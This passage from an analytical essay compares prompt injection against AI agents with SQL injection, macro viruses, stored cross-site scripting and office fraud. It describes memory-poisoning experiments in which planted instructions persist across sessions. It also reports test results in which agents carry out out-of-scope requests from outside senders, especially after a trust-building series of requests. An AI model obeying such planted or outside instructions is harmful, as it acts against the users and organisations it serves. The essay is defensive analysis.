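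| Prompt injection | December 2026 | A theft of up to $200,000 and about 4,000 downloads of a tampered coding tool | Filters, trained models and restrictive designs | Unknown |

Prompt injection looks most like SQL injection did in 2003, with real but scattered losses that an optimist could call manageable. SQL injection's worst period came years later.

The starting dates are not quite equivalent. Newspapers first described macro viruses when one was already spreading, while SQL injection and prompt injection were first described in warnings. Prompt injection also became much more dangerous once models could use tools. It is only three years and ten months old if counted from February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form.

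Attackers will probably move faster against agents than they did with SQL injection. SQL injection became a mass problem after criminals automated it and found a way to profit from ordinary websites. People who attack agents already have the automation, since a model can write and revise their emails. They can also write attacks in ordinary language, without learning how a particular database works.

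Prompt injection has not yet caused mass harm, though macros and email attachments both had by the same age. *Second Thoughts* points out that viruses took 10 to 15 years to become a serious problem for personal computers, and suggests that attackers had little to gain while few people used agents. That explanation is less convincing now that agents are common in offices. Criminals may be earning enough from ordinary phishing, in which case the delay could end quickly once attacks on agents pay better.

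### SQL injection and macros as precedents

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches prompt injection with several established weaknesses, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but prompt injection also has its own entry in MITRE's catalogue. The history of SQL injection shows how slowly good practice spreads, but it is a poor guide to fixing prompt injection, because programmers had a nearly complete fix for SQL injection before the first attack. A company that expects a similar fix for its agent may put off restrictions it needs today.

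Macros are a better comparison for how vendors and customers behave. With both macros and agents, the attacker uses a feature that works as intended, the vendor warns people about it, and tired users approve what they shouldn't. Strict limits on agents could fail as the 2001 macro default did, by interfering with work people value. The later macro block depended on where a file came from, and lowering an agent's privileges after it reads a stranger's text follows the same principle. But a document is still readable with its macros blocked, while an agent that isn't allowed to act on an email can't do part of its job.

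### Stored scripts and agent memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks so that users don't have to repeat themselves. An attacker who gets an instruction into those notes no longer needs to be present when it takes effect. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this attack to stored cross-site scripting.

The researchers tested 486 cases in simulated shopping, travel and finance work. In each, an agent received a hostile request and could save information from it. They then ended the session and started a new one with an innocent request, keeping only the saved files and memory. Across five models, the attack succeeded about 42% of the time. Planting false facts worked far more often than changing the agent's preferences, and getting it to take unwanted actions fell in between. They did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI,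 so the figure may be too high for the best products.

The comparison holds well for the delay between planting an attack and suffering its effects, but less well for the cleanup. A website's owner can search for a stored script and delete it, but an agent may have summarised the attacker's instruction in its own words, so a search may miss it. Schneier and Raghavan note that clearing an agent's memory also removes the context that makes it useful. Testing differs too, because a stored script normally runs whenever someone opens the page, while an agent may never retrieve a planted note, or may ignore it, so a test can easily miss the problem.

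One defense from websites also applies to agents. A careful site escapes a comment each time it displays it, even if the comment has been in its database for years. An agent's software could similarly keep a note from a stranger labeled as untrusted. The label would have to survive every summary and copy, and the Mark of the Web was often lost in much simpler operations. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as only the first step of a longer attack, which gives defenders later chances to stop it. For example, the software can refuse to save the note to memory.

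### Windows 95

*Second Thoughts* compares today's agents with Windows 95, which was also useful and insecure because it was flexible. As antivirus companies blocked particular tricks, virus writers kept finding others. Many early viruses made program files longer, so antivirus software looked for files that had grown. The Chernobyl virus avoided detection by hiding in unused gaps within a file, and reportedly infected 60 million computers.

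Microsoft eventually had to replace Windows 95, which suggests that filters will never catch up with attacks and that AI companies may also have to replace today's agents. But the designers of the safer Windows could draw on what Second Thoughts calls a mature science of secure operating systems, and nobody has an equally well-understood design for a general-purpose agent. CaMeL and similar systems could be early versions of one, but they do less than the agents they would replace. Windows 95 is therefore a good precedent for how long a replacement could take, but it isn't evidence that a suitable one is ready.

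### Fraud against people

Office fraud investigators would recognise the emails that fooled Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's assistant. They contained forged messages from the boss, claims that other departments had already agreed, and warnings about what would happen if nobody acted. Organisations limit how much an employee can pay out, require a second signature and confirm new bank details by telephone, because they don't expect a software update to stop people from believing such things.

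Agents also resemble new employees in how they learn what their job covers. In another test, a user gave an agent a vaguely defined task, and a sender later asked it to do something outside that task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when it had not dealt with the sender before, but 7.0% of the time after a series of legitimate requests. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 improved less, and still complied about a quarter of the time. A patient attacker can exploit this learning by supplying some of the early requests, much as a con artist builds trust before asking for money.

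Fraud is the best precedent for what defenders can realistically achieve. It fits David C's view that the risk will remain after every precaution, and it emphasizes limiting the damage. The main objection is that models make different mistakes from people. For instance, the drive-through worker in Schneier on Security's example would never hand over the cash. Schneier pointed out in a 2024 reply to a reader that people have thousands of years of experience with human assistants' mistakes and very little with AI assistants' mistakes.

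Companies can't just give agents the same payment limits as staff. If a company lets each of its 200 clerks pay invoices of up to $1,000 without approval, one forged email may fool a few of them but is very unlikely to fool them all. If the company replaces the clerks with 200 copies of one agent, an email that fools one copy may fool the rest within minutes, and the company could lose up to $200,000 if each copy pays one invoice. It would need a limit on the copies' total payments.
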